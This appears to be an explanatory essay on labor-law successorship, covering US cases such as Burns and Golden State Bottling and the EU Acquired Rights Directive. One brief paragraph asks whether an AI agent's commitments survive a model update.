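# When a new employer inherits labor obligations: US successorship, the EU Acquired Rights Directive, and updated AI agents

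## What happens to workers' rights when the employer changes

Successorship is the set of labor law rules that determine which obligations to workers bind a new employer when a business changes hands. For example, a plant that makes pump housings might be sold on a Friday and reopen on Monday under the buyer, with the same hundred people at the same machines. Under the old owner, the workers had a union and a contract, with two years left to run, that set a machinist's pay at $31 an hour. A colleague whom the old owner had fired in the spring for organizing was still waiting to hear whether she would get her job back. These rules determine whether the buyer has to talk to the union, pay the $31, and rehire the fired worker.

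American and European law differ on what happens to workers' rights when the employer changes. Under both, though, much depends on exactly what the owner sold, which nobody on the shop floor can see.

### Shares, assets and lost contracts

Suppose a company owns a plant, and the company's owner sells its shares. The company is a legal person in its own right, so it is still the party that hired the workers and signed the contract with their union. *Labor Law Successorship* (Rock and Wachter, 1993) states the ordinary corporate rule that a firm sold through its stock keeps all its liabilities. When two firms merge, state statutes pass the liabilities of the firm that disappears to the one that survives.

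Enick Trucking, a small company, had a contract with a Teamsters local when Walter Enick sold all his stock in the company to William Fiore on January 18, 1972. Within thirty days it was renamed Bill's Trucking. According to the union, the company discharged nine drivers the day after the sale. The company replied that it had offered them work on different terms, and that in any case the discharges came before the sale. A district court dismissed the union's suit, reasoning that an old employer's labor contract never binds a new one. The Third Circuit, a federal court of appeals, reversed in *General Teamsters v. Bill's Trucking, Inc.* (1974), pointing out that under that rule an employer who disliked a contract could get rid of it by selling the business. It sent the case back for a finding on whether this was the same corporation, or at least substantially the same business, without declaring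 the contract binding. It also allowed for a possible exception when a large company buys a small one's stock merely to put its only asset to an unrelated use.

In *National Labor Relations Board v. Topinka's Country House Inc* (1980), a company argued that the sale of all its stock and the transfer of its liquor license had made it a new employer, free from its union contract. The labor board rejected this argument, and the Sixth Circuit agreed with the board.

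Now suppose the owner keeps the company but sells its building, machines and customer list. The new employer is a different legal person that never signed anything with the union. Under American corporate law, such a buyer generally takes on only the debts it agrees to assume. Courts make exceptions, for instance where the deal is a merger in all but form, where the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or where the sale defrauds creditors.

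Rock and Wachter defend the rule that lets a buyer take a business's assets without its liabilities. If the seller thinks a pending liability will cost $1 million and the buyer fears $2 million, both do better when the liability stays with the seller. Creditors lose nothing so long as the buyer pays a fair price, since the seller can pay them out of it. This protects a supplier with an unpaid invoice much better than it protects a machinist, who is mostly owed future work that the seller can't provide without a plant. Thüsing and Horler (2012), in *Transfer of Undertakings*, describe the same problem in Europe, where the old employer, with no business left, could dismiss its workers on operational grounds, and they had no contract with the buyer that entitled them to a job.

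Workers can also get a new employer without a sale. For example, a cleaning firm loses the contract for an office tower to a rival that hires most of the same cleaners, though the two firms may never have dealt with each other. Rock and Wachter call this a shift of work and note that the corporate cases have no such category, presumably because nothing passes between the firms that a creditor could pursue.

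Rock and Wachter reviewed the American cases and concluded that the form of a deal alone predicts nearly all the outcomes, although courts and the labor board often insist that they look at substance. Many of the labor lawyers they cite find this arbitrary and think workers have lost protection because of it, while corporate lawyers complain that workers get too much. Rock and Wachter themselves think the form usually tracks a real difference between handing over a going concern and selling off its parts. The pump plant is a hard case for this view, because its buyer could take over the whole going concern by buying assets, and its hundred workers would experience the change the same way under either form. Rock and Wachter concede that with enough paperwork an asset sale can often replicate a merger, and that tax often drives the choice between them.

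### The American system

The American cases arise under the *National Labor Relations Act* (1935), which covers private employers and excludes government bodies, farm workers, supervisors and independent contractors. Employees under the Act have the right to organize and to bargain through representatives they choose, or to refrain from doing so. The Act also prohibits unfair labor practices, such as firing someone for supporting a union or refusing to bargain with one. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) administers the Act. By statute, it has five members, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent, and a General Counsel who decides which cases to prosecute.

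A union represents the workers in a bargaining unit, whose boundaries the Board sets. A unit can cover a whole employer, one plant, or one craft. The union needs majority support, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described two ways to establish it in *Hospital Menonita de Guayama, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2026). Either the Board holds an election and certifies the result, or the union shows the employer proof of majority support and the employer recognizes the union. The union then bargains for everyone in the unit, including those who voted against it. After a valid election, the Act bars another election for twelve months.

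Once a union is recognized, it and the employer have a duty to bargain. They must meet at reasonable times, negotiate in good faith over wages, hours and other conditions of employment, and sign whatever they agree on if either side asks. Neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession. Any deal they reach is a collective agreement, the kind of contract that sets the $31.

An employer with a duty to bargain does not have to agree to the union's terms, but the duty still limits what it can do. According to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*, an employer generally may not change pay or hours until the two sides reach agreement or deadlock. It must also supply relevant information when the union asks. Rock and Wachter report, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that a skillful negotiator can delay deadlock for as much as two years. The duty also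 spares a union facing a new employer from having to organize the plant again, which it might fail to do.

A union that claims an employer broke the collective agreement can sue for breach of contract under section 301 of the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, though an arbitrator usually ends up interpreting the agreement. A claim of an unfair labor practice goes to the Board. The trucking union tried both. The Board dismissed its charges against Bill's Trucking, but the Third Circuit still let the contract suit go ahead.

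In a Board case, someone files a charge within six months of the conduct, the General Counsel decides whether to issue a complaint, an administrative law judge typically hears the evidence, and the Board makes an order. The Board cannot enforce the order itself, so it can petition a federal court of appeals to do so. The losing party can petition the court to review the order. For example, Hospital Menonita took over a unionized hospital in 2017 and later stopped bargaining with the union. In 2022, the Board ordered it to resume bargaining. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in 2024, the Supreme Court vacated that judgment, and on July 21, 2026 a different panel ruled for the hospital by two votes to one.

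In between, the Supreme Court had told judges in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies on questions of law. The D.C. Circuit majority therefore decided afresh whether the Act allowed the Board's rule shielding an inherited union from challenge for up to a year, and held that it did not. Judge Randolph, dissenting, thought *Loper Bright* was irrelevant because Congress gave the Board in particular the job of making labor policy. This disagreement matters more for successorship than it might elsewhere. Rock and Wachter quote the Supreme Court's 1974 remark on "the absence of congressional guidance" about successors. The Board and the courts built the doctrine case by case, so a good part of it depends on who has the final say on what the Act means.

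### The European directive

In Europe, the rules began as legislation. France had a statute on the subject by 1928, and Germany passed one in 1972. Britain had none, and at common law the transfer of a business ended the workers' contracts. As mergers multiplied in the 1970s, the member states' governments, acting through the Council, adopted the Acquired Rights Directive on February 14, 1977, and gave themselves two years to put it into national law. They amended it in 1998, largely to reflect how the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had interpreted it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2001/23/EC* (2001) consolidated the two texts and is the version now in force.

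The Directive applies only if there has been a transfer. Article 1(1)(b) requires the transfer of "an economic entity which retains its identity", defined as "an organised grouping of resources which has the objective of pursuing an economic activity". The activity may be central to the business or ancillary to it. Thüsing and Horler give the example of a company canteen, which can be a separate entity within a firm that makes something else. The article leaves open how to tell whether an entity has kept its identity, a question the Court of Justice has spent decades on.

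The Council addressed the Acquired Rights Directive to the member states, which had to pass their own laws to achieve its result and give workers a way to sue. A German machinist therefore relies on section 613a of the German civil code, while a French machinist relies on the *Code du travail*. Each country decides who counts as an employee and may treat workers better than the directive requires. German law, for instance, lets a worker object to moving to the new employer and stay with the old one, at the risk of losing the job if the old employer has no work left.

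To keep these laws consistent, EU law gives national judges a procedure called the preliminary reference. A judge who is unsure what the directive means can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice, and a court whose decisions nobody can appeal must generally do so. The Court of Justice interprets the directive, and the national court then applies that interpretation to the facts and decides the case.

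The wording of the Acquired Rights Directive differs between languages. The English text covers changes of employer that result from a "legal transfer" or a merger, while the German, French, Dutch and Italian texts use words meaning a transfer by contract. In *Redmond Stichting* (1992), the European Court of Justice took the wider reading and held that even a public authority's unilateral decision can bring about a transfer. Thüsing and Horler agree, because the reason the business changed hands makes no difference to the worker.

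On share sales, the European rule matches the American one. The directive calls the old employer the transferor, meaning whoever ceases to be the employer because of the transfer, and the new one the transferee. When only the shares change hands, nobody ceases to be the employer. Acas, the British workplace-advice body, accordingly advises in *What a TUPE transfer is* that the TUPE regulations, which Britain made under the directive and has kept since leaving the EU, are unlikely to apply to a transfer of shares or equipment alone.

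Buying a company's shares does not by itself make the buyer its workers' employer, but absorbing the business afterwards can. Personnel Today's *Court of Appeal TUPE risks following a share sale* recounts the case of a worker named Millam, whose employer's shares another company had bought. The buyer then paid the staff's wages, ran their pension scheme and handled the acquired firm's sales, and the two boards met together. The English Court of Appeal held that Millam's employment had passed to the buyer because it had taken over the business.

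### What can pass to a new employer

If the plant changed hands through an asset sale, the buyer is a new employer. The workers' three demands are then separate legal questions, and a court can grant one while refusing another.

The union's claim is about the future. It would require the buyer to recognize the union and negotiate with it, but leaves open what the two will agree on. The claim to $31 an hour has fixed content, so if the old terms bind the buyer, there is nothing to negotiate until they expire. The fired machinist's claim concerns a wrong that the seller committed before the buyer was involved. Granting it would hold one company responsible for another's misconduct, which requires a justification that the other two claims don't need.

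In the United States, a new employer may have to bargain with the existing union but is generally not bound by a union contract it never accepted, as the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Burns* (1972). A year later, in *Golden State Bottling*, the Court allowed the National Labor Relations Board to make a buyer remedy the seller's unfair labor practice if the buyer knew of it. The EU Acquired Rights Directive goes further and transfers the employment contract itself to the new employer.

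Software can now go through something similar to the Monday reopening. An AI agent is an AI system that acts and makes arrangements for someone over many steps, such as agreeing a delivery schedule with a supplier and then managing the deliveries. Its operator is the person or company that runs it and for which it acts. An update is any change to the agent's underlying model, training, instructions, tools or stored memory. Suppose that on Friday the agent promises the supplier, whom lawyers would call the counterparty, thirty days' notice before any change to the schedule. Over the weekend, the operator installs a new model under the same name. Does the promise still bind the agent on Monday, and could the tests that courts use to decide whether a business is still the same business answer that question?

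## NLRB v. Burns (1972): a duty to bargain without the old contract

In *John Wiley & Sons v. Livingston* (1964), the Supreme Court came close to binding a new employer to an old collective agreement. The publisher John Wiley & Sons had absorbed a unionized company in a merger, and the union sued to make Wiley arbitrate what it still owed the workers under the agreement. The Court held that Wiley had to arbitrate. It reasoned that owners could rearrange their businesses as they liked, but that federal labor policy also called for some protection for workers against a sudden change of employer. The Court left the arbitrator to decide how much of the old agreement, if any, still applied, and added that the duty to arbitrate might not survive if the business changed too much.

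American labor law calls the old employer the predecessor. The new employer is a successor if it continues the business closely enough to inherit some obligations to the workers. Wiley was a successor and had to arbitrate. In Burns, a dispute over 42 security guards, the NLRB relied on the Wiley case to argue before the Supreme Court that a successor inherits the whole agreement.

### The guards at the Lockheed plant

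The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Burns International Security Services, Inc.* (1972) concerned a contract to guard a Lockheed plant at the airport in Ontario, California. Wackenhut had guarded the plant for five years. On February 28, 1967, a majority of its guards voted for the United Plant Guard Workers, and the Board certified the union on March 8. On April 29, Wackenhut and the union signed a three-year collective agreement. But Wackenhut's contract with Lockheed ran only until June 30, and Lockheed had called for bids. On May 15, Lockheed told the bidders about the union and the agreement, and it then chose Burns.

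Burns started work on July 1 with 42 guards, 27 from Wackenhut and 15 from other Burns sites. It wanted the guards in a different union, the American Federation of Guards, with which it had agreements elsewhere. In June, it had told the Wackenhut guards that they had to join this union to work for Burns, and that Burns "could not live with" their existing agreement. *Who Mugged the Ordinary Successor Employer?* (Jacob, 2021) adds that when guard Thomas Ware asked about pay and hospitalization, nobody would answer him, and the rival union's organizer kept pushing a membership card at him. On July 12, the United Plant Guard Workers asked Burns to recognize it and honor the agreement, but Burns refused to do either.

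The Board found that Burns had unlawfully helped the rival union, a finding Burns did not contest on appeal. It also found that Burns had unlawfully refused to bargain and to honor the agreement. It ordered Burns to apply the agreement retroactively and pay the guards whatever they had lost, with 6 percent interest. Binding Burns to the agreement departed from the Board's earlier decisions, which had consistently required a successor to bargain with the union but not to follow an agreement it had never accepted.

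### Five votes for the duty to bargain

The Supreme Court upheld the order to bargain by five votes to four. Justice White, writing for the majority, started from the text of the National Labor Relations Act, which requires an employer to bargain with the union that a majority of workers in an appropriate unit have chosen. Burns's guards did the same work at the same plant, and most of them had belonged to a bargaining unit whose union the Board had certified less than four months before Burns took over. The Board could therefore reasonably conclude that the union still had majority support.

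On this reasoning, the duty came from Burns's decision to hire those guards. It did not matter that Burns had bought nothing from Wackenhut and had never dealt with it. A cleaning firm that wins an office tower's contract from a rival and keeps most of the cleaners is in the same position. The relevant figure is the old workers' share of the new workforce. If Burns had hired 20 Wackenhut guards and brought in 22 of its own, the Wackenhut guards would have been a minority. The Board's lawyer had suggested at oral argument that a "substantial number" might be enough, but the Court's holding rested on a majority.

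Justice Rehnquist dissented on this point, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justices Brennan and Powell. He pointed out that nobody had shown that most of the 42 guards wanted the union. Some of the 27 might have voted against it in February, and nobody had asked the other 15. If all 15 newcomers opposed the union, it would have needed support from 22 of the 27 for a majority.

Ordinary turnover raises a similar doubt about majority support at any unionized employer, so the Board presumes, almost conclusively, that a certified union keeps its majority for about a year. Extending that presumption to Burns was harder to justify, since more than a third of its guards had arrived at once from outside the unit. Rehnquist also doubted that a single plant was the right unit for Burns. Wackenhut and the union had agreed on that unit, but Burns moved guards between sites and managed many sites together.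 The majority did not address this question because the Court had declined to review it.

Rehnquist disagreed more deeply about the purpose of successorship. He compared workers to other creditors, who can sometimes claim a debtor's assets even after someone else buys them. He thought a new employer should inherit obligations only if it acquires some of the assets that the workers expected the old employer to use to keep its promises. Burns had acquired none, and had won the work over Wackenhut's opposition. Rehnquist worried that if hiring the workers were enough to transfer the obligations, an employer that won business from a competitor would hesitate to hire the competitor's workers. He thought the Board might still have justified an order to bargain if it had properly inquired into the bargaining unit.

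His theory fits the pump plant, where the buyer takes the machines, but it would leave the cleaners without their union whenever the contract changed hands. The majority's theory covers both cases. Its weakness is that the new employer, by choosing whom to hire, has considerable control over whether it must bargain.

### Nine votes against the old contract

All nine justices agreed that Burns did not have to honor the agreement. Section 8(d) of the Act provides that the duty to bargain "does not compel either party to agree to a proposal". Congress added this in 1947 because it was concerned that the Board was starting to judge which concessions employers should make. In *H. K. Porter* (1970), the Court had held that the Board could not impose a contract term even on an employer that had bargained in bad faith over it. The Board's order in Burns went much further by binding the company to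 every term of another employer's agreement.

The Board replied that workers would otherwise lose what they had won in earlier negotiations, and that the resulting uncertainty would lead to disputes. The Court accepted that preventing industrial strife was an important aim of the Act, but thought that imposing the old terms could also cause strife. A buyer might take over a failing business only if it could change the staffing, location or organization of work. A union might have made concessions to a struggling employer that it would never make to a rich one. In either case, the old terms would no longer match the bargaining strength of the two sides.

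The Court's concern about limits on dismissals fits the facts of the case better than its point about dying businesses, since Burns was not rescuing one. About 92 percent of collective agreements at the time put some limit on dismissals. If the agreement had bound Burns, the Wackenhut guards would arguably have been its employees from the start, and Burns could have brought in its own 15 guards only as the agreement allowed.

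In *Emerald Maintenance* (1971), a case about services at an Air Force base that went out to bid every year, the Board had also recognized that an employer expecting to lose its contract has less reason to resist generous terms if its successor will have to pay for them. It made an exception in that case to the rule it was defending in *Burns*. Wackenhut had signed its three-year agreement with the guards two months before its contract with Lockheed expired, but it was also bidding to keep the work and would have been bound by the terms if it had won.

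The Court distinguished Wiley on two grounds. Wiley was a lawsuit to compel arbitration under section 301, whereas section 8(d) expressly limits what the Board can order when it finds an unfair labor practice. Wiley also involved a merger, where state law generally passed the old company's liabilities to the surviving company, and Burns had not merged with anyone. The Court left some room for old agreements to continue. A successor might find it easier to keep the agreement than to face turmoil, and in some sales or mergers the Board might find as a matter of fact that the successor had assumed it.

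*Burns* left open whether a union could avoid its limits by suing for arbitration instead of going to the Board. In *Howard Johnson* (1974), the Court largely ruled this out. The company had taken over a restaurant and motor lodge but hired only a small minority of the staff, and the Court held that it did not have to arbitrate under the old agreement. Since then, *Wiley* has been most useful to a union when the old employer has disappeared in a merger and its workers have stayed in their jobs.

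### Who sets the first wage

The guards could still have won back pay on another ground. Employers may not change pay before reaching agreement or deadlock with the union, and the Board had applied this rule to successors even when the old contract did not bind them. From its first day, Burns paid the guards less than Wackenhut had, without bargaining over the cut.

The Court held that Burns had not changed the guards' terms of employment, because it had no earlier relationship with them and the wage it offered was the first it had set for them. A successor is therefore ordinarily free to choose its initial terms, meaning the pay and conditions on which it first hires the predecessor's workers.

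At the pump plant, this right could matter more than the duty to bargain. Suppose the buyer offers the machinists $24 an hour instead of $31, and enough of the old workforce accepts to make up a majority of the new one. The buyer must then negotiate with the union, but it can keep paying $24 during the talks. The union has to bargain to recover the $7 an hour its members already had, about $14,500 a year for a full-time machinist.

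The Court added, as a qualification, that a successor should consult the union before setting terms when it is "perfectly clear" that the successor plans to keep everyone in the unit. In other cases, it wrote, nobody can know whether the union has a majority until the employer has finished hiring. This passage did not affect the outcome, and the Court did not explain how clear a plan had to be. Lawyers have argued about the passage for more than fifty years because an employer it covers has to keep the $31 until it reaches agreement or deadlock with the union.

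The Board gave its main answer in *Spruce Up* (1974), where barbers went on strike over a new employer's terms on the employer's first day. It held that the exception applies only if the new employer misleads the workers, actively or by implication, into believing that it will keep them all on unchanged terms, or invites them to take jobs without first making clear that it intends to set new terms. An employer that announces lower pay along with its job offers remains free to set its own terms, because some workers may turn the offers down and it is therefore not "perfectly clear" that all of them will stay.

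Boeing's takeover of a NASA contract shows how much this reading allows. Trans World Airlines (TWA) had provided support services at the Kennedy Space Center for seven years, and in March 1971 the Machinists union represented 1,054 of the workers there. In its winning bid, Boeing planned to draw 85.6 percent of its workforce from the people already doing the job, and priced their labor at its own, substantially lower rates. When Boeing began work on April 1, only 380 of its 970 workers, or 39 percent, had come from TWA.

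The union argued that a plan to hire nearly everyone triggered the exception, whatever the pay. In *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), Judge Robinson, writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Board's decision for Boeing. Boeing's plan had depended on lower pay from the outset, and the small number of workers who joined suggested how much the pay had deterred people.

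Robinson gave two reasons for thinking the Board's reading sensible. First, a worker who hears that she will keep her job, and hears nothing about a pay cut, may stop looking for other work. The exception protects her, whereas a worker who knows about the cut can make other plans. Second, if any encouraging word about jobs triggered a duty to bargain, new employers would say as little as possible, which would leave workers worse informed. He conceded that the rule oddly gives the union a say over initial terms mainly when the employer has proposed no large cuts, and so when there is least to negotiate about.

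### Has the exception become the rule?

Jacob, who has practiced labor and employment law for forty years and represented employers, argues that the Board and the courts have since turned the exception into the rule. He relies mainly on three cases.

Nexeo Solutions agreed in November 2010 to buy Ashland's assets and keep its employees. Ashland told the employees that their pay would be no lower and their benefits "substantially comparable". In February, Nexeo sent job offers that changed their health insurance and pensions. Every worker in the unit had accepted by February 23, more than a month before Nexeo took over on April 1. The Board held that in November Nexeo had already lost the right to set initial terms, because Ashland had been speaking for it and had given no clear warning of changes. Nexeo met the union three times before the takeover, but this did not change the result, because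 the two sides had reached neither agreement nor deadlock.

First Student, a school bus company, told drivers and monitors on March 2, 2012 that it usually hired 80 to 90 percent of the existing workforce. When they asked about conditions, it said they were subject to negotiation. It announced its new terms on May 17, and the buses started running on August 27. The Board and a divided D.C. Circuit held that the announcement came too late.

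Creative Vision supplied the workers who load garbage trucks in New Orleans. In May 2011, it told 20 of the 44 loaders what it would pay, and it told the whole group on the morning of June 2, just before they started work. The Board held that the company had told too few workers in time. The Fifth Circuit agreed and said that an announcement on the first day leaves people no time to rearrange their affairs. The court also held that in a takeover this quick, the duty to bargain could arise before the union had asked to negotiate. According to Jacob, the Second Circuit takes the same view, but four other federal appeals courts require the union to ask first.

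He argues that Burns itself would fail the modern test. The company recruited Wackenhut's guards for a month, refused to tell them what it would pay, and revealed the lower wage only on July 1. The Supreme Court still let it set its own terms. He concludes that if Burns could do so, then Nexeo, First Student and Creative Vision could too, because they all behaved better.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, though. By the Supreme Court's account, Burns told the guards in June that it could not live with the existing agreement, a fairly plain warning that their terms would change. In First Student, the D.C. Circuit held that an employer need only convey that it intends to make changes and can work out the details later. Burns arguably conveyed that. It also brought 15 of its 42 guards from elsewhere, so it is hard to say it had a perfectly clear plan to keep everyone. And the Court found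 no evidence that, after Burns's duty to bargain became apparent, it changed the terms it had offered in June, which suggests that the Court did not picture the first-day surprise that Jacob describes.

Jacob also argues that the exception imposes the substance of an agreement on an employer that never accepted it, which section 8(d) forbids. But the employer is under the same restraint as any other employer with a duty to bargain and no current agreement. Unlike an employer bound by a contract, it can change the terms after a deadlock, though that difference may not feel real to a buyer paying $31 an hour in the second year of talks.

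He would let a successor set terms freely until it had both hired a representative workforce, mostly from the predecessor, and received a request to bargain. On this approach, the "perfectly clear" sentence merely describes the many employers that choose to deal with the union early. That reading is hard to reconcile with the sentence's statement that consulting the union before fixing terms will sometimes be "appropriate".

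Three litigated cases can't show whether the exception now covers most takeovers. An employer that announces its new terms at the start gives the union little to litigate, so employers that use Burns successfully rarely appear in reported cases. The cases do show that an employer can lose its freedom to set initial terms through its first message about jobs, and that announcing the new terms in full months before opening day may not restore it. An employer can avoid this fairly easily by saying in that first message that pay and conditions will change.

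Unions have attacked Spruce Up from the opposite side from Jacob. In the Nexeo case, the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation) and the Service Employees International Union asked the Board to overturn it. They wanted a successor to be required to bargain over initial terms whenever it plans to keep the existing workforce, even if it announces a pay cut at the same time. Like Jacob, they argued that the decisions under Spruce Up are muddled and depend too much on small facts.

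### Hiring around the union

The duty to bargain depends on whom the successor hires, so the simplest way to avoid it is to hire fewer of the predecessor's workers. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Burns that the Board had never interpreted the Act to require a successor to hire all of them. But an employer that refuses to hire people because they belong to a union commits an unfair labor practice, whether or not it is a successor.

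If the employer has broken the law in this way, the Board has to decide what would have happened otherwise. Jackson Kelly's *A Perfectly Clear Win for Successor Employers in Recent NLRB Decision* (2019) describes how the Board has done this. In *Love's Barbeque* (1979), the employer would have hired all of the predecessor's unionized workers if it had not been trying to avoid the union. Nobody could know what terms it would have offered them, so the Board resolved that doubt against the employer and required it to restore the predecessor's terms retroactively, as if the "perfectly clear" exception had applied. In *Galloway School Lines* (1996), the Board extended this remedy to employers that had discriminated against only some of the workers.

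In *Ridgewood Health Care Center* (2019), the Board overruled Galloway. Ridgewood had unlawfully refused to hire four of its predecessor's union employees. With those four, the predecessor's workers would have been a majority, and the Board agreed with its administrative law judge that Ridgewood had to recognize the union. But it held that Galloway had extended the Love's Barbeque remedy well beyond the narrow exception in Burns. The remedy now applies only where the successor would have kept all, or substantially all, of the predecessor's workforce.

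Suppose the pump plant's buyer needs a hundred people and would have hired 55 of the old workers. It illegally rejects six of them for supporting the union, which leaves 49, and it pays everyone $24. Under Galloway, it would have had to bargain and restore the $31 wage during bargaining, while under Ridgewood it has to bargain but can keep paying $24. One argument for this result is that a buyer that had lawfully hired all 55 could also have paid $24, because it would never have had a perfectly clear plan to keep everyone.

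However, the lawful buyer would have had to bargain with the union from the beginning. OnLabor's *The Trump NLRB Just Made Labor Law Even More Toothless* objects that an employer that breaks the law can enjoy the lower wages for years before the Board orders it to bargain, by which time the union is much weaker. Such delays are realistic, since Hospital Menonita took over its hospital in 2017 and was still in court over its duty to bargain in 2026. An order to start bargaining cannot make up for the years the union went without it, and Ridgewood lets the employer keep most of the money it saved during that time.

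### The Board's position in late 2026

The Board appears to still apply both Spruce Up and Ridgewood. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), published on November 19, explains that Board precedents stay binding until a new decision replaces them, and that by tradition the Board overturns one only with three votes. For about a year, until January 2026, the Board had too few members to set any precedent. In August, the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, which gave the majority enough votes to start overturning precedents.

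So far, the new majority has targeted other precedents. Its first reversal, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, concerned how far an employer may discipline workers who lose their temper on a picket line. In a memorandum of August 26, General Counsel Crystal Carey asked the Board to revisit decisions from the Biden years, including rulings on severance agreements, dress codes and work rules, according to Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB*. Neither Spruce Up, which is decades older, nor Ridgewood, which a Republican majority decided in 2019, dates from those years. If this Board takes up initial terms, it seems more likely to move toward Jacob's position than toward the unions'.

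The D.C. Circuit's July ruling against the year of protection for inherited unions also left the duty to bargain in place. In Legal 500's *Tim Garrett And Hunter Yoches Examine Impact Of D.C. Circuit Decision* (2026), the two lawyers say that a successor must still recognize the union and bargain with it, but can now act on objective evidence that the union has lost its majority. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Strikes Down NLRB Successor Bar in Major Post-Loper Bright Ruling* notes that the ruling does not overturn the year of protection at the Board itself. An employer that relies on the ruling may therefore lose before the Board and have to ask the D.C. Circuit, which can review any such Board order, to set it aside.

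## Golden State Bottling v. NLRB (1973): paying for the old employer's wrongs

The pump plant's fired machinist wants her job back from the new owner, which did not fire her. In *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), a year after *Burns*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed such a claim. The case concerned Kenneth Baker, a driver-salesman for the Pepsi-Cola bottler in Sacramento. Golden State, which owned the bottler, fired him for his union activities on August 16, 1963, when he was its leading driver-salesman.

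In June 1964, the NLRB found that the firing was an unfair labor practice. It ordered Golden State and its "successors, and assigns" to give Baker his job back, with back pay for the earnings he had lost. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 1965, but a dispute over another part of the case delayed the final decree until November 1968. Golden State had already sold the business's assets to All American Beverages on January 31, 1968, while Baker was still out of his job.

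According to the Ninth Circuit's *Golden State Bottling Company, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1972), All American kept all but two or three of about 50 employees, all 12 distributors and every manager, and it sold the same drinks to the same customers without a break. In 1971, the Board ordered All American to reinstate Baker and made both companies liable for his back pay.

### How the Board proved that the buyer knew

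The order depended on whether All American knew about Baker's case when it bought the business, and no witness testified that it did. The Board relied mainly on evidence about Eugene Schilling, the manager who had fired Baker and then followed the litigation closely. Schilling took part in at least one negotiation over the sale, and the contract required him to agree to stay on as general manager for a year. The Board inferred that he had told his future employer about the case.

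Schilling and Golden State's president, Edwin Crofoot, denied telling All American about the case. Crofoot testified that the buyer had asked him directly about pending litigation and that he had forgotten the case, although he had approved substantial legal fees for it. The trial examiner believed neither of them, partly because documents suggested that the two men had tried to hide the sale from the Board. In December 1968, for example, more than ten months after the sale, Schilling offered Baker his old job on behalf of Golden State, which no longer had a bottling business. The examiner also held it against All American that it never called its own negotiators to testify.

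*Golden State Bottling Company, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1973), the transcript of the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument, shows that several justices were skeptical. One pointed out that disbelieving the denials left the evidence evenly balanced, while the Board had the burden of proof. The evidence looks thin. Hiding the sale from the Board doesn't show that anyone told the buyer about Baker, and a buyer that asks about litigation may well not know of any. But the Court did not decide whether it would have drawn the same inference, because it reviews such findings only when an appeals court has badly misapplied the standard of evidence, and it saw no such error here.

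### From Perma Vinyl to Golden State

The Board had repeatedly changed its position on whether honest buyers had to remedy a seller's violations. It held in 1944 that they did not, and later in the decade that they did. In 1954, after two appeals courts refused to enforce its orders, it went back to excusing them, but in *Perma Vinyl* (1967) it held them responsible again.

Perma Vinyl, a plastic pipe maker in Florida, had unlawfully fired four workers. United States Pipe and Foundry bought its assets in December 1964, after a hearing on the charges but before any decision. It kept the plant running with much the same workforce and made Perma Vinyl's president the plant manager. Judge Bell (1968), in *United States Pipe and Foundry Company v. National Labor Relations Board*, upheld the order to reinstate the four. He reasoned that their jobs still existed, that only the new owner could give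 them back, and that it had bought the plant knowing of the claims. He did not have to decide whether a buyer could also owe back pay, because Perma Vinyl had paid what it owed up to the sale and the Board had asked for no more.

*Golden State* settled that question. The companies relied on section 10(c) of the National Labor Relations Act, which directs the Board to issue an order when a person "has engaged in" an unfair labor practice. All American had not engaged in one. The U.S. Supreme Court relied instead on the Board's power under the same section to take affirmative action that carries out the Act's policies. The Court had already accepted that Board orders could reach a sham buyer, or one that acquired a business to help the seller escape an order. Such a buyer need not have committed an unfair labor practice either, so the "has engaged in" wording could not protect All American.

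### What the Board has to show

All American was a bona fide purchaser, an independent company that had bought the business honestly. The decision matters mainly for such buyers, since the Board could already pursue buyers that were not bona fide.

The buyer must also have acquired substantial assets and continued the business without interruption or substantial change, a comparison the Court developed further in *Fall River Dyeing* (1987). The Court reasoned that workers who stayed would see their jobs as essentially the same, so if Baker remained out of work, they might conclude that the new owner also punished people for organizing. Workers would have no reason to conclude this about a buyer that stripped the plant and sold the machines.

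The buyer must have known, when it bought the business, that the violation remained unremedied. Knowing of a pending charge can be enough, as it was for United States Pipe. In *Musikiwamba v. ESSI, Inc* (1985), a race discrimination case that borrowed the *Golden State* reasoning, the Seventh Circuit explained that the buyer needs time to renegotiate, so a lawsuit that names it on the day of the sale comes too late to serve as notice. The court added that the buyer is normally responsible for finding out what the seller owes. A buyer therefore can't count on avoiding liability by not asking.

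The Board must give the buyer notice and a hearing before holding it liable. The buyer can dispute that it is a successor or that it knew of the violation, but not whether the firing was unlawful. The Board's lawyer told the Supreme Court that a buyer could also try to show that it had no room for the returning worker, and might then only have to put him on a preferential list for future vacancies.

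### Who owes what to Baker

The two companies were jointly and severally liable for the back pay, so Baker could collect the whole amount from either, or part from each, but could not collect it twice. Only All American could give him a job, so it alone had to reinstate him.

Golden State argued that its share of the back pay should stop growing on the day it sold the business. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because an employer should not be able to escape responsibility for its own violation by selling the business, and because a second debtor protects the worker if the first becomes insolvent. The seller can therefore end up owing more back pay if the buyer delays reinstatement, but the Court said the seller could address that risk in the sale contract.

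The Board used the profits of Golden State's most successful distributor, not just Baker's old wage, to calculate his losses. In October 1964, Golden State had started turning its best drivers into distributors, who bought the drinks and resold them at a profit, and the Board found that Baker would have become one. Distributors are independent contractors, whom the Act does not cover, but Baker had been an employee when Golden State fired him, and the Court allowed the calculation.

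### Adjusting the price

The Court weighed the order's benefits against its cost to the buyer. The order compensates the victim. It also reduces the risk of unrest among the remaining workers and the risk that they will be too afraid to organize. The Court also noted that an employer trying to stop a union may fire the union's most active supporters first, leaving the other workers without leaders. It thought the cost to the buyer was fairly small, because a buyer that knows of a claim can pay less for the business or have the seller promise to reimburse it (an indemnity).

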